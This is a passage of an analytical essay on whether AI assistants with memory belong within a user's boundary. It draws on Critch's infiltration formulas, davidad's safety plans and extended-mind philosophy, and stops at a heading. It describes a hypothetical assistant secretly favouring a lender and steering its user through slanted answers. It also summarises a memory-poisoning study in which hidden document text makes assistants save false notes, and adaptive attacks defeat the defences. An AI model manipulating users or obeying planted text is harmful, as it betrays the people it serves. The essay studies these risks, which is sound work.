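Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, $t$ numbers the time steps, and $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the steps into one figure, such as their average or maximum. The first formula measures how much learning about the rest of the world would help you predict what Ruth will think and do next, if you already knew everything about her at this moment, including her thoughts, actions and perceptions. If it would help, the world is reaching her by some route other than perception. The second formula measures how much knowing her interior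 would help you predict what happens outside her boundary, if you already knew the world and the boundary.

The last part of Critch's definition describes a system by a decision rule, which takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives the probability of each possible next $V$ and $A$. Since the rule leaves out $E$, it can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the error scores he suggests, the average error of the best possible rule at each step equals the infiltration. A low error means only that the rule predicts the system's behaviour, even if that behaviour is foolish. Critch calls a system living if its decisions maintain its boundary and its decision rule. The definition is deliberately circular, and a cell that permanently opened its membrane would soon stop meeting it.

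Critch accepts some boundary crossings. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running and that rule opens Bailey's boundary, DNA crosses the boundary without violating it. If Alex forces its way in, the boundary is violated even though the same DNA crosses. The number of bits could be identical in both cases, so infiltration alone can't distinguish them. In a sense, Ruth opened her own boundary when she turned on her assistant's memory. That gave the assistant permission to write notes about her, but it is much less clear that it gave the provider permission to rewrite them.

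### A condition weaker than human values

David Dalrymple (davidad) hoped to use boundaries to build a safety condition for AI systems. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a collection of his remarks on the subject, quotes him as calling the defence of sentient beings' boundaries "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". He also preferred it to corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off), which he thought shifted responsibility to someone else.

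His 2022 plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, relied on what he called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that there is a set of features of possible futures that people can understand and score, and that keeping every score near zero is feasible and would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Boundary violations were his main candidates for these features. He later explained that people would keep a superintelligent system in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks over limited periods, after verifying that the plans met the safety criteria. In March 2024 he added a note that his Safeguarded AI programme had largely superseded this early draft.

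*Safety First* justifies the modest aim by arguing that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't occur, and that preventing those is hopefully easier than making an AI system want everything people want. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* describes the result as a minimal morality for the first AI systems, and davidad endorsed that description as his best hope at the time.

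Davidad never expected boundaries to cover all of safety. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, he agreed that things like clean air and clean water would probably need separate rules. He wanted to formalise prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding them from cooperation. He also gave the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour. Without a formal way for her to give permission, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery. Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols" might provide this, but davidad didn't see how to work out the mathematics. There was therefore no formula for distinguishing a crossing from a violation, as there was for infiltration and exfiltration.

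Another limit of the plan matters more for Ruth. The plan could save people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside the boundary, but it would probably not save them from dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and an AI system would have to cross it to treat them.

### One stored bit

A small example shows how much depends on where the boundary is drawn. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Critch. Let $M$ be one entry in Ruth's memory store, where 1 means she declined the loan and 0 means she only postponed it. At each step, an outsider flips the entry with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. The outsider's decision is part of the environment.

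As with the coin toss earlier, infiltration is zero if the memory store is outside Ruth, even though the flipped entry may still lead her to sign the wrong contract. This is because the entry reaches her only through her screen, which belongs to $P$.

Now move $M$ into $V$. Someone who knows the entry's present value can't be sure of its next value, and learning what the outsider has decided removes all of the uncertainty:

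$$I(M_{t+1}; E_t \mid M_t) = -0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Reclassifying part of the boundary can remove this figure without protecting anything. Software adds entries to the store through a write channel. $P$ consists of the parts of the boundary that the environment mostly controls, so if the provider mostly controls the channel, the channel seems to belong in $P$. The outsider's flip then counts as a kind of perception, and infiltration returns to zero. In practice control is shared, since Ruth's words prompt most of the notes. For shared features, Critch has suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side has more control. But whether someone forged Ruth's note shouldn't depend on which side has slightly more control over the channel.

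Infiltration also depends oddly on the probability of a flip, peaking at one bit when the outsider flips the entry half the time. An outsider who flips it nine times in ten gets the same 0.47 bits as one who flips it once in ten. An outsider who always flips it gets zero, because anyone who knows the present entry can predict the next one, so the outsider's decision adds no information. The best decision rule for Ruth would then include "reverse the loan note at every step", as though this were her habit. A provider that rewrote every "declined" as "postponed", without exception, would also score zero.

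Critch's formulas apply to a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, so the analyst can partly fix the problem by choosing a wider distribution. If the outsider never gets access in half the histories, the first certain flip scores one bit. But the score then depends on which alternatives the analyst considers realistic. A more direct remedy is to block the outsider and check whether the note comes out differently.

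Exfiltration is measured similarly. Copying a new bit from Ruth's interior into the provider's records adds at most one bit of exfiltration. It adds nothing if the provider could already work out the bit from what it had, so a second copy of a note the provider already holds adds nothing, whatever the provider intends to do with it.

### What changes when the assistant moves inside

This table shows how several events would score under three possible boundaries, assuming that nobody could have predicted the events from Ruth's state alone and that the write channel isn't part of her perception.

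| Event | Only her body inside | Body and memory store inside | Whole assistant inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a note | No infiltration | Infiltration | Infiltration |
| The provider retrains the model to favour one lender | No infiltration | Only if it changes what the model writes in her notes | Infiltration |
| The assistant misleads her in an answer | No infiltration | No infiltration | No infiltration |
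| The provider logs what she types | No exfiltration | No exfiltration | Exfiltration |
| The provider shuts the model down | No infiltration | No infiltration, if her notes stay intact | Infiltration |

The main benefit, shown in the first row, is that a ban on infiltrating Ruth now protects her notes. Inclusion also helps with an objection from a commenter on the compilation of davidad's remarks. Suppose AI systems automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. People die, although nothing has crossed their skin. The compilation's author replies that if the systems had promised their support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. If the systems people depend on were inside their boundaries, switching those systems off could itself be a violation, so the promise might not be needed.

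The row about a misleading answer is the most troubling. If the assistant is outside Ruth, its answer reaches her through perception, so infiltration is already zero, but a rule could add conditions on what an AI system may show people. If the assistant is inside her, its answer travels from one part of her interior to another, so no rule about her boundary applies to it. The assistant is then in the same position as the cancer in davidad's plan. This gap matters in practice because experiments find that an assistant's answers can shift what people believe.

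Moving the model inside the boundary lets the measure detect when the provider retrains it to favour a lender, which smaller boundaries miss. The retraining puts information into Ruth's interior without it passing through her perception. But the measure only detects changes. If the model already favoured that lender when Ruth signed up, the bias came in with the assistant, and the measure gives no reason to remove it.

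Correcting the assistant is harder too. Safety researchers generally want developers to be able to repair or switch off a faulty AI system, but under the outermost boundary, doing either is like performing surgery on the user. Ruth could consent, but the provider would also need consent from millions of other users of the same model, and one refusal might block a repair that the others need. Requiring consent would also give a badly behaved AI system more protection the more deeply it was embedded in people's thinking.

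The compilation quotes Critch's own account of corrigibility in terms of boundaries. He wants an AI system to respect a boundary around a person's ability to decide independently whether to correct it, and so not to interfere with her perceptions, actions or thoughts about that decision. This requirement is sensible if the system is outside her, but if it is inside, some of her thinking about whether to correct the assistant takes place in the assistant. For example, Ruth might well ask it whether its advice about loans has been any good.

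Finally, including a cloud-based assistant makes Ruth's boundary very leaky. If the assistant is outside her, her typing is an action that the provider receives in the normal way, but if the assistant is inside her, her typing is internal traffic, and every log of it that the provider keeps is exfiltration. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* describes how, in general, information leaks both in and out when a system's interior spreads past the boundary someone has drawn for it.

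A leak this large could mean either that the provider is continually violating Ruth's boundary or that the analyst drew the boundary in the wrong place, since Critch defines a boundary as something that approximately separates inside from outside. The formulas don't determine which explanation is correct. Worse, the more a provider reads and rewrites the store, the stronger its argument that the store was never inside Ruth. The case for counting an assistant as part of her would be much stronger if it ran on her own encrypted device.

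The middle column shows the view that only the personal layer belongs to the user. This view avoids the trouble over shutdowns and most of the exfiltration, but it places the model, which writes the notes, outside the user. Ordinary note-taking then counts as infiltration to the extent that a note depends on anything other than what Ruth has said and seen, such as the model's own random choices. Treating the write channel as perception removes this false alarm, but it also removes the alarm for forged notes.

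### Several boundaries instead of one

One fix is for a safety rule to use several nested boundaries, as Kirchhoff and Kiverstein did in describing minds. The first would surround Ruth's body, the second would also include her notes, and the third would also include the model. The rule would then have to specify which boundary applies in each case. A natural choice is to judge each party by the largest boundary that excludes that party.

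An intruder is outside all three boundaries, so he may not touch the notes or the model. The assistant can't excuse its conduct by being inside a boundary that it helps to form, so its conduct is judged against Ruth's body and notes. Its answers then count as perceptions again, and an additional rule against deception can apply to them. The provider is also outside all three boundaries, so repairing the model is still a crossing. Crossing an outer boundary could be allowed when it is necessary to protect an inner one, as a surgeon cuts skin to reach a tumour. But the surgeon has the patient's consent, and the provider should get Ruth's without going through the assistant it is about to repair.

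Nesting has a bloat problem, because if Ruth and her assistant together have a boundary, Ruth and Miriam may have one as well. In an online discussion, one participant argued that friends who act together form a unit with its own membrane, and that families, companies and cities do too. An AI system can't defend all of these equally, because people leave friendships and companies close. The participant wanted a weighting that gives individual people most of the protection.

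### Boundaries that come in degrees

That suggests giving up the sharp line. In another exchange, someone asked whether consciousness ends at the brain or includes a person's robotic limbs, or even her web searches, chat AI and note-taking app. The reply compared the situation to a landscape where closely connected things lie near each other and the height of the ground shows how much they can sense and control one another. A brain and its arm form a very high hill. One can draw a line around a hill and treat it as a person named Bob, but this loses a lot of detail.

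*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives a mathematical version of graded boundaries. It assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how nearly independent the inside and outside are, given a local blanket, with 1 meaning complete independence. The paper works within Karl Friston's theory of living systems, in which perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy, and it argues that neither can be defined where the value is 1. A perfect seal therefore isn't the ideal, because an agent behind one couldn't perceive or act.

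Treating boundaries as a matter of degree fits some familiar facts. A ten-year-old plainly has a boundary of their own that didn't exist at conception, but nobody can name the day it appeared. An assistant also becomes part of someone's life gradually. A graded rule might give Ruth's memory store a weight of 0.5, so that the outsider's flips would count for about 0.23 bits per step instead of 0.47. It could give the notes she relies on more weight than the ones she has never seen.

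It is hard to decide what the weight should measure. If it measures how much information flows in both directions, an online game that Ruth plays on Sunday evenings would probably outrank two years of notes, which amount to a few pages of text. But the entry about the fee was tiny, and it cost her a lot. One could weight by importance instead, but then the rule would have to specify what matters to Ruth, and davidad chose boundaries partly to avoid specifying that.

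One comment on the dialogue with davidad suggests a less elegant solution. Where several boundaries are possible, people could choose one by preference, custom or law, as they already do for property and town borders. An AI system could then enforce the boundaries that the law protects. This would be easy to apply once legislators had decided whether memory stores fall within the user's boundary. But an AI system could no longer discover boundaries by studying the world, and that possibility was much of their appeal as a basis for safety.

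### Protecting the decision process

Another repair protects Ruth's way of deciding, wherever it runs. It relies mainly on Critch's distinction between crossings and violations, and secondarily on measuring leaks. On this view, the edit to the note was wrong because it changed what Ruth would decide without giving her decision process a chance to accept or reject it. A manipulative answer is wrong for the same reason, whether the assistant is inside or outside her. Shutting down the assistant is acceptable if Ruth can still decide in her own way afterwards, or if she has agreed to it.

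This gets the cases right more often than any drawing of the boundary. But someone has to specify Ruth's decision process, and her behaviour alone won't reveal it. If an outsider always flips the note, a rule that fits her behaviour perfectly will include the interference. The analyst could use Ruth as she was at an earlier time as the standard, such as in March, before anyone touched the note. That works over seven months, but over ten years it would treat everything she had learned since as an intrusion.

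Critch lists changing preferences among the problems a theory of boundaries should help with, and he considers people's openness to each other's influence useful because it helps them cooperate. So the process worth protecting must include the ways Ruth changes her mind. She may let Miriam talk her out of a purchase, and may want her assistant to do the same.

The nested version is probably the most usable for now. It requires only a list of what belongs to each layer and a record of who is acting, both of which a provider could supply. The decision process is the better thing to protect, but nobody has a test for it. Without one, a system could justify almost any interference by claiming to protect Ruth's true way of deciding.

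### Whether a blanket can follow something that moves

To protect a process wherever it runs, an AI system must also keep track of it. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't be used to do this. There is a separate dispute over whether the blankets are real features of the world or only features of models, but Eisenstat's objection would apply even if they were real.

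Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper in it hops left or right depending on what it sees. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of the model's variables. A blanket wide enough to contain both possible paths also contains a lot of empty air. If the blanket covers only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, the grasshopper leaves it at the first hop. Finding out which way it went doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the whole probability model, including the hops that didn't happen. A single variable that follows the grasshopper around would avoid this problem, but Demski points out that the modeller would then have already identified the agent and wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

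Ruth's assistant moves around far more than a grasshopper does. Her notes may be stored in several data centres, and different machines may produce consecutive answers, depending on demand. A blanket drawn around particular servers would also enclose processing for thousands of strangers, and within hours it might no longer enclose any of Ruth's.

John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantities that make the inside independent of the outside, including ones defined after the model is built, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post acknowledging that he had wrongly assumed blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. He also observed that Critch's boundaries are only approximate, so they aren't strictly Markov blankets.

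The reply preserves blankets but makes it harder to say what causes what. In a causal model, light can cause a perception and a decision can cause an action. Quantities defined afterwards don't automatically have such causes and effects, and Demski thinks Critch needs these causal relations to distinguish inputs from outputs. Without that distinction, there would be exchanges of information but no infiltration or exfiltration.

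A memory store is easier to track as it moves than a grasshopper is. The notes in Ruth's account are well defined wherever the servers are, and the provider's database already tracks them. But it can do this only because somebody labelled the notes as Ruth's. This is very close to Demski's original complaint, and it means an AI system would have to rely on the provider's records to find Ruth's boundary.

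### Regulating the pair

Some researchers argue that if an assistant is part of its user, safety shouldn't depend on guarding a line between the two. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that nobody can make AI safe by constraining it as an external system. They say safety has to come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI system shape and limit each other's thinking, and designers focus on getting the pair right.

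Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti and colleagues have proposed a "System 0", in which AI selects and arranges information before the person starts thinking about it. For instance, a recommendation feed has already filtered the options by the time its user starts choosing. Gutoreva and colleagues conclude from this that ordinary oversight comes too late, because the user supervises the system with thoughts it has helped to form. They acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct empirical support.

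They favour an arrangement in which people set the goals and make the value judgements, while AI contributes calculation, pattern-finding and alternatives. They want to avoid unstructured delegation, in which people hand over the evaluation as well. Their design suggestions are fairly conventional. Systems should show where information comes from, communicate uncertainty, make sources easy to compare, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high.

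Gutoreva and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that AI systems have no real goals or intentions. They reply that the effects on the person are the same either way. The second is that existing research on automation already covers the problem, through suitable levels of automation and well-calibrated trust. They think this research assumes that a human supervisor can always regain control, and that AI agents working through long tasks undermine this assumption. The third is that people and AI systems adapt too differently to coordinate properly. They reply that people often coordinate well with partners who contribute very different things, as a novice does with an expert.

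Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI system are coupled. One is the mutual information between their decisions over time. Suppose Ruth and her assistant each make a yes-or-no judgement about every loan, and each says yes half the time. Their judgements share one bit of information per loan if they always agree, but also if Ruth always does the opposite of what the assistant advises. And when they agree, the figure can't be used to tell whether Ruth copies the assistant, the assistant flatters Ruth, or both have read the contract carefully. The other measure is how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. It would at least distinguish agreement from contradiction, but someone who rejected good advice at random would look independent. Gutoreva and colleagues say that they haven't validated the framework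 and that how to measure its concepts remains an open problem.

The claim that external constraints can't produce safety is also stronger than the argument for it supports. In October, Ruth and her assistant were working together as designed. She asked a sensible question and the assistant consulted her records. Better regulation between the two of them might have prompted her to check the fee, but a lock on the memory store would have prevented the loss more reliably. A lock would not stop an assistant from making her a little more comfortable with debt in every conversation. That danger arises within the pair, where boundary rules are weakest and the proposed mutual regulation could help most.

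Kanwal and Tran address this kind of slow change more directly in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people's preferences are layered and changeable, and that people partly construct them while interacting with technology. An AI system that only tries to satisfy its user's preferences is therefore trying to satisfy preferences it helps to change. They propose treating alignment as control over how preferences change over time. For Ruth, this would mean asking how her attitude to borrowing had developed over two years with the assistant, as well as whether each answer suited her on the day. A boundary rule protects whatever attitude she has now, even if the assistant gave it to her. Guiding how her attitude changes requires someone to decide which changes are good, and if the provider decides, Ruth may need a boundary against the provider.

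## Altering, updating or withdrawing the assistant

An intruder who changes Ruth's assistant is the easiest case to judge, because he has no right to change it. But her provider often has good reasons to change it, and companies are normally free to stop offering a product.

### Planting and erasing beliefs

Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who opens Otto's notebook while Otto is asleep and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd. The next time Otto wants to see an exhibition, he walks to 43rd Street. If the notebook holds Otto's standing beliefs, the intruder has replaced one of them without touching or waking him.

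The philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes acquisition manipulation, which plants a belief, from eradication manipulation, which erases one. Whoever edited Ruth's note erased one belief and, unless a belief counts as hers only if she endorsed it in the past, planted another. Erasing is probably harder to notice. If Ruth had opened the altered note, the words "terms fine" might have puzzled her, but if the note had been deleted, she would have seen nothing odd. The assistant would then have advised her from its general knowledge of loans, and the advice might have sounded just as well informed.

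Causing people to gain or lose beliefs is not wrong in general, since teachers do it. Clowes and colleagues argue that the problem is doing it covertly. But suppose the intruder changes the address at midnight and changes it back at five, before Otto wakes. According to embedded cognition, the intruder only meddled with Otto's property, whereas according to the extended mind thesis, Otto held a false belief for five hours. That hardly seems a serious injury, which suggests that much of the harm in the original case comes from the wasted walk. Yet most people would object strongly to a surgeon who altered one of their memories under anaesthetic and restored it before they woke.

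### How often planted notes work

Ruth's intruder needed access to her memory store. Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document or web page that the user will show to her assistant. He can't read or edit her memory store, and he takes no part in her later conversations. He hides text in the document or page that leads the assistant to save a false note about her, such as that she prefers a certain brand of drink. The note has no effect until a later request causes the assistant to retrieve it.

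The researchers tested six models that were current in spring 2026, since replaced by newer ones: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They made 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false note, using news articles, legal filings, code and other realistic material. In 500 pairs the attacker wanted to change what the assistant said, and in the other 200, what it did with tools such as file handling. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

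| What the researchers measured | Notes meant to change answers | Notes meant to change actions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the note itself | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Separate program saves the note | 14–86% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Saved note comes up for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved note changes the result of a related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole attack succeeds, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
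| Whole attack succeeds, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The models were vulnerable at different stages. GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the notes meant to change answers, but only 42% of those it retrieved affected related conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 64.2% but followed 69% of those it retrieved. The researchers also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that real products are vulnerable but not how often an untested attack would work.

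A planted note had very little effect unless its subject came up, but then it often guided the result, much as Otto's notebook entry about the museum does. The attack therefore works best when the note functions as a belief would.

The defences worked unevenly. Instructing the assistant not to save notes from outside documents stopped the attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the notes meant to change answers. Pulipaka and colleagues then used a program to refine the instructions against evasive attacks, which cut the rate to 6.2% or less for every model. But when they let the attacker adapt to the new instructions, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. Combining the simpler instructions with labels marking outside text as untrusted held Kimi's rate to about 3% even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved more than half of the notes meant to change answers. Scanning documents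 before the assistant reads them also looked promising, and the best scanner was very good at locating the hidden text.

An assistant could also ask its user to approve each note before saving it, which would make past endorsement a security measure. The requests would be a nuisance, since assistants save most notes without being asked, and some people would approve everything. Approval also wouldn't have helped Ruth, because her note was accurate when the assistant saved it and was edited later.

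### Taking the intruder for a part of oneself

Memory poisoning works because the assistant treats a stranger's text as information about its user. Zebrowski (2019), in *Hacking the extended mind*, discusses a similar confusion about whole components. The computer security expert Paul Syverson has argued that an adversary could convince a system that something foreign is part of it, which he compares to gaslighting. Zebrowski points out that if objects around us can be parts of our minds, we are vulnerable to the same trick.

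The usual worry about intrusion is that something foreign will get past the boundary. In Syverson's case, the victim instead extends the boundary to include the foreign thing and then defends it, even against people who try to warn her about it.

Suppose a lender secretly owns the company behind Ruth's assistant. For a year the assistant gives her excellent advice on train times, recipes and tax, and she gradually stops checking it. The assistant now meets the extended-mind conditions of regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement. It could then begin to favour the lender without anyone breaking into anything or editing a note, and a rule against interfering with Ruth's mind would protect the assistant.

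It is hard to say what would make this incorporation false, though. If use, access and endorsement are enough to make something part of a mind, then an assistant that gains Ruth's trust is part of hers, however it does so. An engineer can check a suspected foreign component against the system's design, but Ruth has no design to check against. A test for false incorporation would therefore have to look at more than how she treats the assistant.

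Telakivi and colleagues suggest one way to do this. They imagine Jari, who buys an AI memory enhancer and at first enjoys recalling long-lost incidents. Then the device misfires and feeds him vivid images of events that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on a distorted picture of his past. Telakivi and colleagues observe that when a device makes someone a more capable moral agent, people readily count it as part of that agent, but they see Jari as an agent whose device hinders him. Their explanation is that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to her, including the capacity to deliberate about what she ought to do, and Jari's device damages that capacity. By this test, the lender's assistant would be foreign to Ruth even if she trusted it completely.

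One objection is that brains produce false memories too, and nobody says that the brain tissue responsible lies outside the person. Telakivi and colleagues can reply that they distinguish between being part of someone's thinking and being part of her as an agent. The lender's assistant could then be part of Ruth's thinking even if she would be better off without it. But removing it might not restore her to how she was. Telakivi and colleagues warn that people can lose skills they have handed over to a device, and that Jari might keep his distorted view of the past after he gives up the enhancer.

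### Updates nobody asked for

In a passage that Clowes and colleagues quote, Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo say that a manufacturer needs informed consent before it updates an AI extender, discontinues it or accesses its data. They base this on the extended mind thesis and, under a strict interpretation of it, compare modifying the extender to modifying the user's brain.

Clowes and colleagues test this claim with an example adapted from Clark. A woman relies on a wearable display for accurate facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that causes wrong answers in certain situations and fixes it without telling her. If the display is part of her mind, the manufacturer has changed what she believes without her knowledge, as the intruder did to Otto. Yet she would presumably welcome the fix, and she might have grounds to complain if the manufacturer had left the bug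 alone.

One could at least require the manufacturer to notify her. Clowes and colleagues doubt this would achieve much, since she is unlikely to object. They add that the manufacturer would have to know how to contact her, which would compromise the anonymity that best protects her mental privacy. The second argument isn't convincing, because the display could show a notice, and the provider of a persistent assistant has an account for each user anyway.

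A stronger argument against relying on consent is that many apps depend on online services that keep changing, so an app may stop working if its user refuses an update. Delaying a security fix may also be as questionable as installing it without consent. A provider that found a security hole in Ruth's memory store and waited for her permission to fix it would be looking after her badly.

Consent doesn't distinguish the basketball fix from the edit to Ruth's note. Neither woman consented to the particular change, and advance consent to changes in general doesn't help, because a provider could write terms of service that permit almost anything. The user's interests are a more promising basis for the distinction, since the fix helped one woman and the edit harmed the other. But even if the lender's terms had improved over the summer, so that the edit helped Ruth, the note would still misstate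 what she had decided in March.

Reversibility doesn't distinguish the two changes either, since both are easy to reverse. Being able to reverse a change also does Ruth little good unless she knows that something has changed, and restoring the note wouldn't cancel her signature.

A better approach is to ask what each entry is supposed to match. The woman with the display wants its entries to match the results of basketball games, which the manufacturer can look up. Ruth wants her note to match her decision and her reasons for it, and only she can say what those were. If the lender drops its fee, the provider could reasonably add a new, dated note saying so, but it shouldn't rewrite the old one, because that would replace her judgement with its own. This approach does rely on a form of consent, because a user who adopts the tool for a purpose sets the standard it should meet, and has already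 agreed to corrections that bring it closer to that standard.

Changes to the model are harder to judge this way, because users seldom have a precise standard for how an assistant should reason or talk. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, provides an easy case and a hard one. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI reversed an update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Few people want advice from a flatterer, so this resembles the basketball fix. The hard case is from September 2025, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. Even if the switch was good for users, it overrode a choice they had made.

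When a provider's idea of what is good for users conflicts with what users have chosen, the provider should at least tell them about the change and, where this is safe, let them return to the old model. Users can then correct the provider if it has misjudged them. Returning is usually feasible, though only the company can bring the old model back. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a retired model completely.

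Sometimes no arrangement suits everyone. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app to help millions of people, and can no longer afford to maintain the prototype. Someone who judges actions by their overall results might accept the loss to the testers, while someone who thinks people have a right to keep their minds intact would forbid it. Consent could help if the company warned the testers before they joined that the prototype might not last. Asking them afterwards would help little, because they would already need the app.

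### When users lose an assistant or companion

If a persistent assistant is part of its user's mind, withdrawing it should damage that mind. No study has tested this directly, but several have recorded how people react when a company changes or retires an AI system they are used to. The reactions could be evidence of a lost tool, a lost relationship or a lost part of the mind. If people have lost a tool, we should expect complaints about interrupted work and poor replacements. If they have lost a relationship, we should expect grief for someone else, and perhaps a feeling of betrayal. If they have lost part of their mind, we should expect changes in themselves, such as missing memories or lost abilities.

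An early case is Replika, a companion app that about half of its users treated as a romantic partner. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Users wrote 24 positive and 23 negative posts per day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so the removal very probably caused it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, though only from 0.13% to 0.65%. After seven weeks, the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

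De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate their reactions from 0 to 100. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing their Replika, rating both 75 on average. But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other product. Mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Since only mourning set Replika apart from the app, the result fits the loss of a relationship better than the loss of a tool.

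In another survey, 101 users rated how close they felt to their Replika by choosing among pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the other party, that overlapped to different degrees. They chose more overlap for Replika than for a close friend, but less than for a close family member. The scale measures closeness, so the overlap with Replika doesn't show that it had become part of users' minds, any more than the greater overlap with family members shows that relatives had.

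GPT-4o is a better test case for an assistant like Ruth's, because people used it for work as well as for company. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first protest, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of Lai's categories.

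Wu studied 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a history of working together, the category closest to an extended mind, and most of those posts also mentioned the relationship. These percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has only partly checked the results against human judgement.

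ChatGPT kept running, so these users lost a particular model but kept their accounts. On the view that only the personal layer belongs to the user, they kept the part that was theirs. Many were still distressed, and some said that their companion could not survive the change of model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone would say this about losing another individual, whereas a person who had lost part of her own memory would be more likely to say that she wasn't herself.

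In July 2026, new Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect, and at least two large platforms removed the companions users had created. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a 冷杉RECORD report based on interviews with more than ten users, says that several regarded the companion as an ideal partner or even as another dimension of themselves. Some users moved their chat records to programs on their own computers. Others refused because they thought a companion would no longer be the same after the move, even with all its data. In public, users claimed to be defending their digital intellectual property and denied any emotional dependence. Their public statements are weak evidence of what they had lost, because the rules forbid services to encourage such dependence, which gave users a reason to avoid talking about love.

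Keeping the records doesn't preserve everything. When the companion company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, users could still export their data, but the company did not promise that their characters could continue elsewhere. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) points out that a chat log preserves what a character said but not how it would reply next, which also depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules. For someone who misses a companion, losing those future replies may be most of the loss. Ruth would lose less, because another model could read her note about the fee.

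The reactions are good evidence that people lost relationships, fair evidence that they lost tools, and very weak evidence that they lost parts of their minds. But the studies were poorly suited to detecting that last kind of loss. They surveyed people who loved a companion or joined a protest, and recorded feelings and opinions, not what people could remember or do. A better study would give people decisions like Ruth's before and after a withdrawal. Some participants would lose their notes and keep the model, while others would keep their notes and get a new model. If the personal layer is the part that belongs to the user, losing the notes should make people's decisions worse than losing the model does, even if losing the model upsets them more.

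People can lose part of a memory without grieving, because they often don't know what they have forgotten. If the provider had shut down Ruth's assistant and deleted her notes in September, she might have been only mildly annoyed. But when the lender wrote to her in October, she would not have known why she had once turned the lender down.

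## Manipulating a user through the assistant's answers

Suppose nobody touches Ruth's notes. In October the lender sends her an offer, and she asks her assistant whether to accept it. The assistant retrieves the true entry about the fee and answers that she was right to be careful in March, but that few borrowers repay early and the monthly payments would suit her. She signs, and every part of the system has worked as the provider built it to.

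Critch's formulas detect nothing here, because the answer either reaches Ruth through perception or never crosses her boundary. After two years, she accepts what the assistant tells her about her own affairs as readily as what she remembers. If she judged the answer as warily as she judges the lender's letter, the formulas' failure to detect anything might be acceptable. The answer manipulates her if it bypasses her judgement, which is hard to tell from the words alone because an honest adviser might have written the same ones.

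### Writing with a slanted assistant

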